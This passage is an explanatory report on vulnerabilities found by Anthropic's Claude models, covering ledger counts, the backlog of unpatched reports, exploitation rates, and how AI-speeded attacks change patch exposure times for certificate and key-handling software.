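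A flaw in software that holds keys or checks certificates remains useful to attackers until developers fix it and users install the fix. The largest public record of AI-found flaws is Anthropic's ledger, which lists those its Claude models found in open-source software of all kinds. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted what had happened to these flaws by 2 November 2026, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown.

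| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the developers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

By this count, developers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's figure for the same day is 12%, or 629 patched out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the 629 include every finding for which developers released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't define that status, so it is unclear why 412 patched findings lack it.

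The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes since early September. Over about the same period, Anthropic's total rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity recorded in September.

Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a finding that matches another of its own, so the 1,654 duplicates aren't evidence that anyone else knows about these flaws. VulnCheck, however, also treats them as a sign that others are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

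Even by Anthropic's count, patches are falling behind reports. On 22 May its dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, according to a copy of its text at Openwall (2026). By November, reports had arrived six to seven times as fast as patches, and the number of unpatched reported flaws had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Some of the reports in that backlog don't describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases because developers had asked for everything. By early November, the developers of curl, a widely used download tool, had assessed 25 of these unchecked reports. Nineteen did not describe a vulnerability, and the other six were of low severity. curl is only one project, but results like these mean an unpatched report often doesn't describe a flaw an attacker could use.

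The ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find with Claude in their own products and fix privately. It also can't show how many users have installed a patch, which matters more to an attacker than the patch's release date.

#### The 36-hour average

wolfSSL reports an average of 36 hours between receiving a report and fixing the flaw. This is the company's own figure, without the number of reports or the slowest cases, and an average can hide a serious flaw that took weeks among many quick corrections. The certificate-forging flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found took 13 days from report to public release, nearly nine times the average. The two numbers may both be right, because a developer can correct the code days before customers receive a new version.

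wolfSSL also has paid staff. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* notes that the people who repair open-source software are mostly unpaid volunteers. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, so that more people can help. This makes minor flaws visible to attackers before there is a fix, in return for giving the developers more time for serious ones.

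### How many flaws attackers use

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. But the total has also grown because more organisations are now allowed to issue the catalogue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation. The total doesn't separate flaws that endanger keys from those that only crash a program, and many of the flaws had been in old code for years.

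VulnCheck has found that attackers use about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed stable. At a stable share, if the number of recorded flaws doubles, so does the number attackers use. Other catalogues show smaller increases. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that known exploited flaws grew by 37% while all recorded flaws grew by 105%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's count rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. None of these catalogues shows whether the attackers used AI.

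The 1.4% figure is probably too low, because it includes only detected attacks. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws recorded in November. Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded, because a flaw added to a catalogue of exploited flaws this year may have been recorded long before.

The share is especially uninformative about certificates, because a spy's attack that forges one certificate to deceive a few devices may never appear in a catalogue. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic, and those two do not include the certificate-checking flaws in wolfSSL and Botan. This extends the earlier checks from April to November.

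The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. According to CrowdStrike, 88% of the attacks that follow the publication of a working demonstration begin within 48 hours. In June CISA gave US federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and they must then check whether an intruder has already got in.

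### What defenders cannot speed up

Some devices never receive an update. A camera or payment terminal with an old copy of wolfSSL will still accept forged certificates no matter how quickly the company fixes its code, and the device's owner may not know which library it contains.

Other software does get updates but does not use the faster safeguards. Many programs rely on Mozilla's list of trusted CAs but not on the block list that protected Firefox from the eMudhra keys. To protect those programs, Mozilla removed the root above the weak CAs from the list on 20 October, three days after the report. In *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson acknowledges that the programs would be unable to reach some servers until those servers obtained new certificates. The programs' developers then had to distribute the change. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists new versions of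 Ubuntu's certificate package and of the Go programming language, which users still had to install.

CA keys that manufacturers build into devices are even harder to replace. A browser maker can set a date for dropping a type of CA key, as Google has done for P-256. But a device with a fixed list of roots will trust the old keys for as long as it runs, so replacing the device may be the only remedy. Anyone who computes or steals one of those keys can sign new certificates with any dates, so short lifetimes for website certificates do not help.

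### Who gains from faster searches

The optimistic argument is that defenders can search for flaws first, because developers have the source code before anyone else and can scan it before release, when fixing a flaw costs little and no user is at risk. Dontje also expects the surge in discoveries to level off once developers have worked through the limited amount of old code. Large companies are already fixing more flaws. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

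The opposing argument is that a defender has to fix every serious flaw and get each fix installed, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, and AI helps them read the patch faster. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud executive deSouza (2026) accepts both arguments, expecting AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever but seeing a critical period of risk before then.

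The effect of faster attacks depends largely on how quickly each system installs patches. Suppose AI cuts the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into a working attack from ten days to one. A system is then exposed from day one instead of day ten, until it installs the patch.

| Time until the system updates | Exposure before AI | Exposure with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | None | None |
| 7 days | None | 6 days |
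| 30 days | 20 days | 29 days |
| Never, with five years of use left | 1,815 days | 1,824 days |

Faster attacks matter most for systems whose owners install patches within a week or two, which used to be soon enough. These include many company servers, some of which hold website keys, and a CA that tests every change before installing it on the machines that issue certificates could easily take a week. Faster attacks make almost no difference to a browser that updates overnight or a device that never updates. Searching for flaws before attackers do helps owners who take a week or two to patch only if developers find the flaw before releasing the code, because after any later fix, attackers can again try to exploit the flaw before those owners install the patch.
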